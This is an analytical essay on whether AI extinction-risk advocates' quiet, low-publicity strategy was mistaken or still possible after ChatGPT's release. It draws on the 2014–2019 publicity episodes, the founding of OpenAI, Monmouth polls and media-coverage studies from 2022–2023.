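# Whether quiet AI risk work remained possible after ChatGPT

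## The quiet approach and the claim that ChatGPT ended it

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. A small community of researchers and donors worried about it for most of two decades before many other people did. Until late 2022, most of them worked on it quietly, through research, private advice and staff positions, without seeking public attention.

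OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a year, newspapers and heads of government were discussing extinction risk, and organised resistance to regulating AI had begun to form. Members of the community have since argued about whether their earlier reticence was a mistake. One defence is that ChatGPT, rather than anything advocates did, made AI a public issue, so opposition would have come anyway. The rival view is that earlier, deliberate publicity would have settled how people understood the issue before opponents organised. The dispute also bears on whether anyone could keep working quietly after ChatGPT's release.

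### Reasons for keeping quiet

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), of the institute that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* that the odds of winning over the public were poor. He argued that strategies that need a majority to cooperate require a movement and years of work, and that history books mislead because they select the few movements that had an impact. Success would also depend on luck, on events outside anyone's control, and on whether the public was already willing to listen. He thought "local" strategies, which a small group with funding can carry out on its own, were usually more plausible.

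Many people also expected technical work to decide the outcome. In the comments on *What just happened*, a later retrospective of the field, Wei Dai recalled MIRI planning to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Others in that discussion doubted that this summed up MIRI's strategy, and they disagreed about when MIRI dropped the idea. But in the early 2000s it was fairly common to expect that some bright person would have the crucial insight and build AI in a basement. If AI were built that way, there would be no company to regulate and not much for voters to do. Even so, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of posts on strategy, listed raising awareness as an option, alongside forming a Friendly AI team and finding ways to confine an AI.

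Some people also feared that publicity would do damage. An early essay on governments and AI, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, warned that "we may not want to popularize the arms-race consideration too openly", in case this sped up the race. In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky wrote *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to explain why Open Philanthropy, a large funder, would make AI risk a priority. He wrote that raising the profile of the risk could lead to crude or inaccurate media coverage, which he believed had already happened to some degree, and that such coverage could bring premature or counterproductive regulation. Karnofsky also expected that when very powerful AI came close, many people would be intensely aware of its risks and benefits without being told, which would leave less reason to seek attention early.

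The quiet approach still included work on government policy, aimed at scholars and officials. In a conference talk, Allan Dafoe (2017) called for urgent research on AI strategy and global policy. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn 2020), a chapter whose first version dates from 2016, worked out which considerations deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy.

The fullest list of the community's reasons for restraint comes from a critic of them. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, published three weeks after ChatGPT, collected what people had told her over many months when she asked why nobody tried to slow AI progress. Slowing down at home would hand the lead to less careful developers. Worldwide coordination was hopeless. Campaigning would alienate friends at the AI companies, whose goodwill kept safety on the agenda there. The public could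 not follow the argument, and regulators were too ignorant to write useful rules. (These are reasons against slowing AI, which is a narrower thing than publicity. Somebody could campaign loudly for safety research and never ask anyone to slow down. In practice several of the reasons did double duty.)

Grace answered the arms-race worry with a small game. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. A player who builds loses 1 unit. If anybody builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10, and if there is no disaster, a lone builder takes 10 from the other player. If your rival holds back, building is worth −1 to you on average and holding back is worth 0. If your rival builds, building is worth −6 and holding back −10. The best move is to copy the rival, so "both build" and "neither builds" are both stable. Each player's choice therefore depends on what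 they believe the other will do, and Grace suggested that talking to the opponent could help reach the better outcome. Staying quiet has a disadvantage in this game that it doesn't have in a plain arms race.

The result is sensitive to the numbers, which Grace says she made up. With her payoffs, copying is the best policy only if the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. The median machine-learning researcher in the survey she cites put the chance of AI destroying humanity at roughly 5–10%, which would make the game an ordinary arms race. But as she points out, extinction is surely worse than ten times the cost of the research, and a worse disaster lowers the threshold. I conclude only that the arms-race argument needed a calculation that few people had done.

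Her evidence about persuasion was anecdotal. Uber drivers, a makeup artist and her therapist had all followed the argument well enough, and she suspected that the sceptics who could not be persuaded were people close to the AI risk community. Such conversations are weak evidence about politics, but they count somewhat against the belief that ordinary people could not understand the problem, which seems to have had very little support.

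### The argument over preparation in 2023

In mid-2023 a user called Ras1513 posted *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023) on LessWrong, a forum central to that community. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Ras1513 imagined a different decade before 2020, in which the community had trained people to deal with the media, written accessible material for every level of education, and paid for policy advocates and contacts. Ras1513 wanted all this to have been ready, but explicitly did not mean that anyone should have campaigned before there was cultural interest, so a person could accept the complaint and still think quiet work had been right.

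Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied that he had seen the surge coming and had prepared for it. He expected language models to become good enough in 2023 that Google would see them as a threat to its search engine, and at a party before ChatGPT he had met well-connected people who were growing anxious about AI. So in 2022 he cut back his technical work. He ran a competition for short arguments about AI risk, drafted an overview of catastrophic risks and began a textbook. He finished a paper for lay readers on natural selection among AIs but held it for months, until OpenAI released GPT-4. He now thinks another paper, for machine-learning researchers, came out about a year too soon. This is his own account of his foresight, but it does show someone preparing in advance and timing publication to an outside event.

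Other contributors thought that preparation would have looked pointless at the time. The community was tiny, one wrote, and its capable people already had good things to do. Jason Matheny, for instance, had co-chaired the task force behind the US government's 2016 strategic plan for AI. Nobody knew which policies to ask for or which objections to expect, so a media plan would have gone out of date every couple of years. For fifteen years the average person had cared far more about the economy and health care, and there was no sign that this would change as suddenly as it did with ChatGPT. A contributor at an industry lab had long expected the subject to go mainstream, and had chosen to advise decision-makers privately partly for that reason. This person was surprised by the speed of the change, and would have wanted "huge asks" ready in advance if they had foreseen it.

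The quiet approach may have resulted more from a lack of staff than from any theory of publicity. A former member of the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, recalled a discussion there in about 2019 about the growing hostility between researchers on "AI ethics", who study present harms such as bias, and researchers on "AI safety". The former member expected the quarrel to escalate once worries about AI went mainstream. There were specific things to try, such as visiting each other's conferences, but nobody had the time. The organiser of an AI safety information site gave a less innocent explanation, which was that the community's thinkers had little faith in the wider public conversation and sometimes discouraged people from attempting broad outreach.

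One contributor rejected the premise, arguing that communication since ChatGPT had gone well. Leading researchers had signed public statements, newspapers were sympathetic, polls were favourable and the British government was paying for safety research. The contributor credited all this to twenty years of groundwork, and said only someone who regarded a strict international treaty as the minimum could call it a failure. I find this persuasive as an account of mid-2023, but we can learn little from it about opposition, which had barely begun.

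Interviews with 17 AI safety experts give the critics a bit more support. Asked about the movement's mistakes, three said it had underestimated the chance of winning public support and getting policy passed. One of them, Jamie Bernardi, blamed a mistrust of governments and too little faith that people can solve coordination problems. Holly Elmore suspected motivated reasoning by people who enjoyed technical work and had concluded that it would save the world. The interviewer did not put the point to everyone, so more of the 17 may have agreed, but the interviews are not a poll of the field. Richard Ngo complained that the movement's habits of gathering money and influence and keeping information secret had led many outsiders to mistrust it deeply. If he is right, quiet work can itself provoke opposition.

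### The argument in steps

The defence of quiet work is easier to judge when its steps are apart:

1. Attention to AI came from the product, and from the gains in capability behind it. It was exogenous: its cause lay outside the choices of AI risk advocates.
2. Attention brings organised opposition.
3. So the opposition did not depend on advocates' choices.
4. So caution about publicity cost little, or could not have been kept up.

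"Attention" covers at least three things here. Media attention is how much the press and the public read, write and search about AI. Agenda status is whether officials and legislators are actively working on it. Voter priority is whether voters rank it among the issues that decide their vote. Political salience covers all three, and one can be high while another is low. Matheny's task force shows that AI had agenda status in 2016, when media attention was slight by later standards. Grace thought most people might already see AI as a problem, though not the most pressing one, so they could be concerned about it without making it a voting priority. Contributors to the LessWrong thread assumed that media attention jumped with ChatGPT. One of them also predicted that AI might become a central issue in the 2024 presidential election, which needs a separate argument.

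"Opposition" is also ambiguous. Opposition to AI safety rules is organised resistance, mostly from industry and its allies, to AI regulation and the people who ask for it. Public hostility to AI is popular dislike of the technology over jobs, data centres, children or other harms. Both get called "backlash", but public hostility may help people who want strict rules. Before ChatGPT, the community mostly worried about opposition to safety rules. Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, predicted that a push for regulation would fail because everyone likes technological progress, and that AI researchers would come to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". He did not allow for the possibility that the public might dislike AI of its own accord.

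There is a good argument for step 1. People tend to take AI risk seriously in proportion to how seriously they take the prospect of human-level AI, and nothing before ChatGPT had made that prospect so vivid to so many people. But concern about safety played some part in the founding of OpenAI, and *What just happened?*, the sequel to the retrospective, describes how alignment researchers helped advance AI capabilities. So the attention may have been independent of the community's choices about publicity but still partly a result of other things the community did.

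Step 3 is the weak one, and it can fail even if steps 1 and 2 are true. Suppose the opposition depends on both attention and what advocates do. If advocates do not control the attention (step 1) and more attention means more opposition (step 2), there would have been some opposition in any case, but not necessarily this opposition, at this date and with these targets. Step 3 also requires that advocates' choices make no difference once the level of attention is given, which does not follow from steps 1 and 2.

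Advocates' choices might make a difference in several ways. Whoever drafts a bill has some influence over when companies start fighting it. Opponents can also attack advocates' friends and funders. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in fraud just before ChatGPT appeared, had held a large stake in the AI company Anthropic, and its founder had supported work on AI risk. A contributor to *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* said that opponents brought up the connection as often as they could. ChatGPT did not create that connection. Advocates' choice of allies could also affect partisan coding, in which a position comes to mark membership of one political party.

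Step 4 also has a gap. Even if advocates could not have changed the opposition, silence might still have lost them support, or left them without proposals when ministers suddenly wanted some. The second half of step 4 is a separate claim, about the years after 2022. An adviser can keep briefing officials in private even when newspapers are full of AI. A participant in the 2023 thread who had moved to Washington described perhaps a hundred acquaintances working on AI policy there in ordinary think-tank and government jobs, most of them since before 2022.

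### The rival claim, and what would test it

The rival claim is that if advocates had sought publicity earlier, they would have settled the framing of AI, so that people judged it mainly on safety, for example, rather than on jobs or national security. Opponents would then have had to argue against a view that people already held. For this to work, the public had to be willing to listen before there was a product to try, the first framing had to last through the arrival of ChatGPT, and early publicity had to avoid creating early opponents or new entrants to the race. Yudkowsky's doubts in 2006 were mostly about the first condition, and the essay on arms races was about the last.

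If the defence is right, media attention should rise with product releases and barely change when advocates publish or campaign. Companies should also resist AI rules in much the same way whether or not AI risk advocates helped shape them. It would count against the defence if opponents mobilised around particular bills or open letters, if they attacked advocates' donors by name, or if the parties divided over AI in ways that advocates had helped shape. A rise in media attention alone, however steep, supports only step 1.

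Supporting the rival claim would require cases in which somebody sought publicity early and some trace of their framing remained after 2022. Early publicity that faded within months would count against the claim, as would publicity that mainly recruited competitors. The former Future of Humanity Institute member offered one possible trace, writing that when the UN Security Council discussed AI risk in 2023, some of the people in the room had sensible views partly because people at the UN had read *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the institute's Toby Ord. This is an insider's impression, and a book that reaches diplomats supports the case for quiet work at least as well as the case for a public campaign.

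## Publicity before ChatGPT, 2014 to 2019

Most of the field worked quietly before ChatGPT, but between 2014 and 2019 some people who worried about advanced AI wrote a best-seller, collected thousands of signatures and made headlines in several countries. Although nobody planned this as a campaign to win over voters, it is the closest thing to a trial of early publicity.

### A best-seller and an open letter

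Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a dense book about machines far more intelligent than people, became a *New York Times* best-seller. According to a 2015 New Yorker profile, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, Bostrom argued that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons.

Famous people soon repeated the warning. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for newcomers, collects several examples. Stephen Hawking said that superintelligence "could spell the end of the human race", Elon Musk called it "our greatest existential threat", and Bill Gates said he could not understand why some people were unconcerned. In January 2015, the popular blog Wait But Why (2015) retold Bostrom's argument for readers who were unlikely to read his book. Extinction risk had by then reached a general audience, with no attempt to tone it down.

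Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, complained that many senior intellectuals did not know the recent work, that people reduced complex new ideas to familiar clichés, and that they kept bringing up science fiction. The blogger henryaj gives an example of this kind of reaction in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, went to an effective altruism conference in 2015 where there was a lot of talk about AI catastrophe. He did not take it seriously because it was weird, and has since written that he was wrong.

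Meanwhile, the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, invited people who build AI to a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015, along with economists, lawyers and ethicists. The event was quiet work, although people remember it as the moment AI risk went public. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers allowed no journalists and forbade anyone to share a speaker's remarks without permission. DeepMind's three founders sat on the organising committee. Musk and Bostrom spoke in a session on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction, and Google's general counsel joined a panel on law.

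The public part was an open letter, released on 11 January. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reported over 70 initial signatories, including Hawking, Musk and DeepMind's founders. The signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and did not ask for regulation. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures when *AI Magazine*, a journal for the profession, printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The total later passed 8,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter*.

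*January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) listed more than a dozen outlets that had covered the letter, including the BBC, the *Financial Times* and *Wired*. Some journalists made it sound much more dramatic. One report was headlined *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, but most signatories would not have described a request for research funding that way. The letter had been written for scientists, but newspaper readers mostly got Hawking and Musk's framing of it.

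Musk then gave the institute $10 million for a research grants programme, which opened for applications that same month. The letter had not asked for a law, and it did not lead to one. Coverage of Bostrom continued for a while, with the *New Yorker* profile in November 2015 and a *Financial Times* feature, *Artificial intelligence* (Thornhill, 2016), the following July.

The publicity also made an opponent of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of messages released mostly through Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, includes an April 2016 *New York Times* query to Musk's office about Zuckerberg's remarks. He had called Musk's fears "hysterical" and said that some people "fearmonger" about AI. Zuckerberg had no bill to fight and was only disputing how the risk was framed, so this hardly counts as organised opposition. But he was responding to the warnings,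 more than six years before ChatGPT.

### Asilomar and GPT-2

The Future of Life Institute held a second conference in January 2017, at Asilomar in California. The participants agreed on 23 principles for AI, keeping only those that at least 90% of them supported. One principle was that people should plan for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Another was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The audience was again researchers and companies, and thousands of them signed. The 90% rule favoured wording that hardly anyone could object to, so a company could sign without giving up much. In 2018 the California legislature endorsed the principles in a resolution that had no legal force.

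OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019 was different because it concerned an actual system, a language model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing prose. OpenAI published a small version and held back the full one, explaining that people might use it for fake news, impersonation or spam. The announcement was partly meant to get other researchers to think about misuse before publishing their own models. Journalists wrote headlines about an AI too dangerous to release.

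Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was ridiculous. The language-processing researcher Yoav Goldberg joked that his lab had made an amazing breakthrough but would scrap it in case it fell into the wrong hands. Others called the announcement a publicity stunt, or complained that academics could not check the results. No regulation followed, and OpenAI released larger versions over the next few months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

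The accusation of a stunt looks too harsh in light of the emails. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. In March that year Brockman drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact checker, saying that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. So the company had been thinking about withholding research for three years before GPT-2. (Sutskever also thought openness helped with recruitment in the meantime, so the emails are not purely a record of caution.)

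GPT-2 is an awkward precedent for the view that early warnings build credibility. OpenAI warned specifically that people might misuse the model, critics mocked the warning, and nine months later OpenAI released the model without obvious harm. Because the warning was about misuse, someone who followed the whole episode would have learned very little about extinction risk.

### Public worry, with and without the warnings

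Many Americans were already worried about AI in 2015. The Monmouth University Polling Institute telephoned 1,005 adults between 30 March and 2 April that year and asked how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". It found that 44% were very or somewhat worried. When the institute put the same question to 805 adults between 26 and 30 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release and before the public warnings of that spring, 55% were very or somewhat worried (Monmouth University Polling Institute, 2023).

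| Answer | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% |
| Had heard "a lot" about recent AI developments | 12% | 35% |
| AI would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |

The 11-point rise is probably real. The margins of error are 3.1 points for 2015 and 5.7 for 2023. Only the 2023 margin accounts for the sample design, but a similar correction to the 2015 margin would still leave the rise too large to be explained by sampling error. Two polls eight years apart cannot show how much of the rise came before ChatGPT.

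The 2015 poll also came after the book, the celebrity warnings and the letter, so it is not a clean baseline. But those warnings do not seem to explain the worry. Of the people who had heard nothing about recent developments in AI, 47% were worried, compared with 44% of those who had heard a lot. College graduates, who were presumably more likely to have read about Bostrom, were much less worried (28%) than people with a high school education or less (54%). Perhaps films had caused more of the worry than the Future of Life Institute had. Respondents who have never thought about the subject can also say they are "somewhat worried" without meaning much by it.

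This counts against the claim that the public could not have been reached before there was a product, though Monmouth did not ask whether worried people would have voted on the issue. The biggest change between the polls was in how much people had heard about AI. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good hardly moved, and another pollster had already found it to be 39% in 1987.

Monmouth also asked in 2023 about creating a federal agency to regulate AI, modelled on the one that approves drugs. The idea was favoured by 70% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans. That gap may reflect what each party's voters think of federal agencies in general, but it existed before the open letters and bills of later years.

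### Whether the warnings helped create OpenAI

The most serious charge against the early publicity is that it produced competitors. Ben Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay for *Palladium* magazine, argues that advocates convinced software entrepreneurs that AI was achievable and supremely powerful, and that the entrepreneurs responded by building it. He says he foresaw this and, in 2013, asked two leaders of the movement, one of them the head of MIRI, why raising awareness would help when it might inspire people to speed up AI development. Both agreed that it could make things worse, and neither argued that the benefits would be larger. His account relies on his memory of private conversations, but it is consistent with the fear of arms races that some people in the field had already put in writing.

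The documents record steps toward the founding of OpenAI. Musk and Sutskever were both in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Early that year Altman, then running the start-up investor Y Combinator, published *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic. In a second post he asked governments to regulate its development by monitoring companies, requiring safeguards and funding safety research. He ended by thanking the people who had read his drafts, including Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Both posts are in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*.

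On 25 May Altman emailed Musk that he thought the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, run by Y Combinator. By 24 June he had a plan for a laboratory, with safety as "a first-class requirement".

In the June email, Altman also proposed releasing a public letter on regulation only after the laboratory was under way, when he thought more people would support it. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to the court record reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. So about four months after he publicly asked governments to regulate, Altman was putting the laboratory first.

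In November 2015 Musk wanted OpenAI's founding announcement to appeal more to the public, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed". OpenAI launched on 11 December. A report in the electronics magazine Elektor, *OpenAI*, used the control problem from Bostrom's book to explain the new laboratory's plan to share AI widely.

Fear of Google is a competing explanation. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* describes Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, which Google had bought in January 2014, could create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is AI with human-level general ability). Commenters on the email archive trace Musk's alarm to a quarrel with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, about whether machines should be allowed to replace people. Musk's biographer dates the quarrel to 2013. If that is right, Musk was frightened before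 *Superintelligence* appeared. Another commenter suspected that, without the story about Page, men like Musk and Altman would have found some other reason to build AI themselves.

These explanations are compatible. A person fears Google developing advanced AI first only if he already thinks the prize is enormous, and Altman's own posts connect that belief to Bostrom. The evidence that the conference mattered is thinner. OpenAI was not founded in Puerto Rico, though people sometimes say it was, and the caption to the group photograph names Musk and Sutskever but neither Altman nor Brockman. The publicity probably contributed to OpenAI's founding, but it is quite possible that something similar would have happened without it.

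Not all advocates endorsed the result. Within a week of the launch, a blogger published *Should AI Be Open?*, which the Future of Life Institute reposted. He argued that any usable control over the first superintelligence would be more than we have a right to expect, so worrying about which villain might use it missed the main problem. Someone sent the post to Musk, who passed it to his co-founders. Sutskever replied with his remark about becoming less open. The founders had accepted that AI was powerful and dangerous, but they drew their own conclusion about what to do.

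Landau-Taylor blames the field for much more than publicity. He writes that DeepMind got its first investment from Peter Thiel, who had met its founder at an event held by MIRI's predecessor, and another critical early investment from Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the field. The warnings of 2014 can't have caused any of that. He also lists the recruitment of researchers for the AI companies and Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI in 2017, which came with a board seat for Karnofsky. Much of this was quiet work. His history is evidence that the field's ideas and money sped up AI privately as well as publicly.

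He expects advocates to repeat the mistake with governments. If they persuade Washington that AI is all-important, he argues, it will fund military development instead of slowing AI down. In a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a commenter agreed that the movement's leaders had made poor decisions but defended slowing down, because dangerous AI would probably do some lesser damage first and slower development would leave more time to learn from it. Others objected that he treats delay as a bet that institutions will improve, whereas many advocates want time for technical research, which accumulates even while governments get worse. Some also doubted that officials, who are used to thinking about adversaries, would react as start-up founders had. These replies mostly concern future policy and do not dispute the history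 of OpenAI's founding.

### What follows for the defence and for its rival

If the charge is right, ChatGPT was partly a result of what advocates did in 2014 and 2015. The defence of quiet work assumes that advocates did not cause the attention, so it would not hold for choices made in those years. It does hold for choices about publicity made after 2015, because somebody deciding in 2018 whether to talk to the press could take OpenAI's existence as given. It holds less well for other choices, such as what research to do. Henryaj points out that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both early effective altruists, co-invented the training method that turns a language model into a helpful assistant, and they meant it as a safety technique.

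As henryaj admits, the effect of all this is unknown. Anthropic was privately testing a version of Claude before ChatGPT came out, but people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, so this is poor evidence that another company would have built a similar chatbot without OpenAI. Google is the better candidate. It might well have released one a few years later, though it had more to lose by doing so.

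The charge is at least as damaging to the rival claim about early framing. The best-documented effect of the actual publicity was to recruit competitors, and the framing did not last very well either. Landau-Taylor describes how people with other concerns, such as misinformation and biased algorithms, adopted the name "AI safety". The original advocates switched to "AI alignment" instead of fighting over the name in public, and then lost control of the new name too.

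But this was a weak form of early publicity. Organised efforts addressed scientists and company founders, while celebrity warnings reached everyone else without asking them to do anything. There was no product to point to until GPT-2, which hardly anyone outside the field had a use for. Nobody spent years explaining extinction risk to voters or asking legislators for a particular law, so the period cannot show that such an effort would have failed. Monmouth's figures suggest that some people would have been receptive. The effort would also have reached more people like Altman, since there was no obvious way to tell the public how powerful AI might become without telling entrepreneurs too.

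## The launch of ChatGPT and the public warnings of spring 2023

The first step in the argument for quiet work can be checked, at least roughly, against dates. The first prominent warning of 2023 was an open letter dated 22 March that asked AI companies to pause. Several groups of researchers have also counted news articles from the months around ChatGPT's release.

### A slow December

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and let anyone use it for free. An earlier OpenAI language model, GPT-3, had been available since 2020 without much effect on the general public. GPT-3 was mainly for programmers, and it continued a passage of text instead of answering a question. ChatGPT held a conversation and required no technical knowledge, which probably explains most of the difference in reception.

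ChatGPT worked well in conversation partly because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that Christiano, Amodei and others published in 2017. People compare several answers from a model, and further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. Safety researchers therefore contributed to ChatGPT, but their contribution was technical, and they would have made it even if no advocate had spoken to a journalist.

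*Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (Karanouh, 2023) cites press estimates that ChatGPT had over a million users within a week of its launch and 100 million within two months. Instagram took two and a half years to reach 100 million, and TikTok took nine months.

News organisations were slower. GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search*, which draws on a database of online news from around the world, dates the first sharp rise in mentions of ChatGPT to 4 December. Coverage then levelled off for a month before climbing in almost a straight line from 4 January, and online searches followed nearly the same path. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, saw a similar delay. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, online coverage did not pick up much until January and February,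 and television stations began running almost daily stories about chatbots around the same time.

Karanouh counted headlines about AI or ChatGPT from 100 popular English-language sources between 23 November 2022 and 29 March 2023. The January figure below is an estimate that assumes steady growth from December to February, because Karanouh shows that month only in a chart.

| Period | Headlines | Per day | Multiple of late November |
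|---|---|---|---|
| 23–30 November | 173 | 22 | 1.0 |
| December | 748 | 24 | 1.1 |
| January | about 1,400 | 45 | 2.1 |
| February | 2,716 | 97 | 4.5 |

Journalists wrote hardly more AI stories per day in December than in the last eight days of November, seven of which came before the release. Eight days is a short baseline and December is a slow month for news, so the real increase may have been somewhat larger. Still, ChatGPT's first month seems to have changed which AI stories journalists wrote more than how many, though by February they were writing four times as many.

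In between, other companies had reacted. BuzzFeed announced that it would use ChatGPT to produce content, Google announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February, and Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot the next day. Hendrycks had expected such a reaction from Google. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that articles about companies' AI development spiked in the weeks of 12 and 19 February, and suggests that Bard and the new Bing were the reason.

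The Tow Center's interviewees suggested other causes. Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, thought journalists might be covering the chatbot so heavily because it had direct implications for journalism. Others pointed to small newsrooms that needed web traffic, and to coverage that repeated whatever companies claimed about their products. None of these causes involves AI risk advocates. Competition also had a large influence on companies' decisions to hurry out chatbots in February 2023, while interviews about extinction had very little.

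### How much of the rise came before the first warning

Karanouh's headlines stop a week after the pause letter, so they show how the rise began but not how high it went. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, have the opposite problem. They used Google to collect 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, leaving out sites that charge readers. Their articles run from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, six months on each side of the release, and they report averages for each half. The average was 132 articles a month before ChatGPT and 842 after it. (Their abstract calls this a tenfold rise, but the averages give a factor of 6.4.)

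Combining the two datasets gives a rough answer. Suppose both track the same underlying rise, with the late-November level set at 1. For the six months from December to May to average 6.4, the monthly multiples have to add up to about 38. December, January and February supply 7.7 of that, so March, April and May must have averaged about 10.2. The share of the rise that had already happened by February is then

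$$\frac{4.5 - 1}{10.2 - 1} \approx 0.38$$

or a bit under two-fifths.

This probably understates how much coverage came before the letter. It leaves out the first three weeks of March, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Ryazanov and colleagues mention signs that Google's results favour recent pages, which would inflate the spring figures relative to February's. Image generators had also been attracting coverage since the summer of 2022, so late November was probably busier than the average month before it, and a lower baseline would raise February's share. However, the two datasets cover different outlets and one counts only headlines, so the exact number deserves little weight.

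A good part of the remaining three-fifths of the rise would presumably have happened without the warnings too, because new products kept arriving all spring. At most of the 18 sites, between half and three-quarters of the articles published after the release mentioned ChatGPT by name.

Attention to AI had also been growing before ChatGPT. Earlier studies reviewed by Ryazanov and colleagues found a large rise in AI coverage beginning between 2014 and 2016. In one of them, about 40% of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came from the final year. The rise began around the time of Bostrom's book and the first open letter, but progress in machine learning is a better explanation for it than their publicity, because business and technology were the main subjects of AI coverage in five large American newspapers between 2009 and 2018.

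### What the articles were about

The coverage that followed ChatGPT's launch was mostly business news, and before the letter there was little sign of extinction risk in the headlines. Apart from the search terms and words like "new", the most common words in Karanouh's collection included "Google" (476 times), "Microsoft" (441) and "stock" (396). "Job" appeared 172 times and "ethic" 52 times. Neither "risk" nor "extinction" was among the thirty most common words.

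The longer record that Xian and colleagues compiled looks similar. They gathered 24,827 English-language articles about language models, published between January 2018 and November 2023. A program sorted the articles into 100 clusters, which the researchers grouped by hand into ten topics. Companies' technical development was the largest topic, with 19% of the articles, followed by regulation and security with 16% and business with 13%. Extinction risk had no topic of its own and would mostly have fallen under regulation and security, along with phishing, data protection and the European Union's AI law. About one article in eight came from two press-release services, PR Newswire and Business Wire, so some of the articles were companies' own publicity.

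The topics also differed between countries. Regulation and security was the largest topic in Canada (35% of articles) and Britain (31%), while business was the largest in the United States (21%) and companies' technical development in India (38%). Press releases account for some of the American emphasis on business. People in all these countries could use much the same chatbot, so the product alone does not explain why British journalists wrote so much more about regulation. Even if advocates had no effect on the amount of attention, its framing seems to have depended on local conditions, so they could have had some influence on that.

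Ryazanov and colleagues tried to measure how articles framed AI, using a program that labels the type of situation a sentence describes. For example, a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images gets the label "Warning", with the artists as the speakers. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT to 44.8% after it.

That seven-point rise is small compared with the growth in coverage. Before the release, the 18 sites published about 132 articles a month on AI, of which about 50 (37.7%) had a danger label. Afterwards they published about 842 a month, of which about 377 (44.8%) had one. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317. So roughly four-fifths of the growth in articles about danger came from journalists writing more about AI, and a fifth from a change in how they wrote about it.

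One change in the labels looks more like the work of particular people. "Warning" became three times as common relative to other labels, and sentences about AI became about seven times as common, so reports of someone warning about something must have increased roughly twentyfold. Many of these were probably warnings about scams or cheating, but the second half of the data covers all of spring 2023, so it also includes the pause letter and nearly everything that followed from it.

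Two annotators then read 400 sentences with danger labels, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to specific misuses, such as fraud. Very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% for one annotator and from 16% to 30.5% for the other. This group presumably includes talk of extinction, along with every vague reference to "AI risks". It accounts for between two-fifths and half of the increase, which is best read as an upper limit on extinction risk's contribution.

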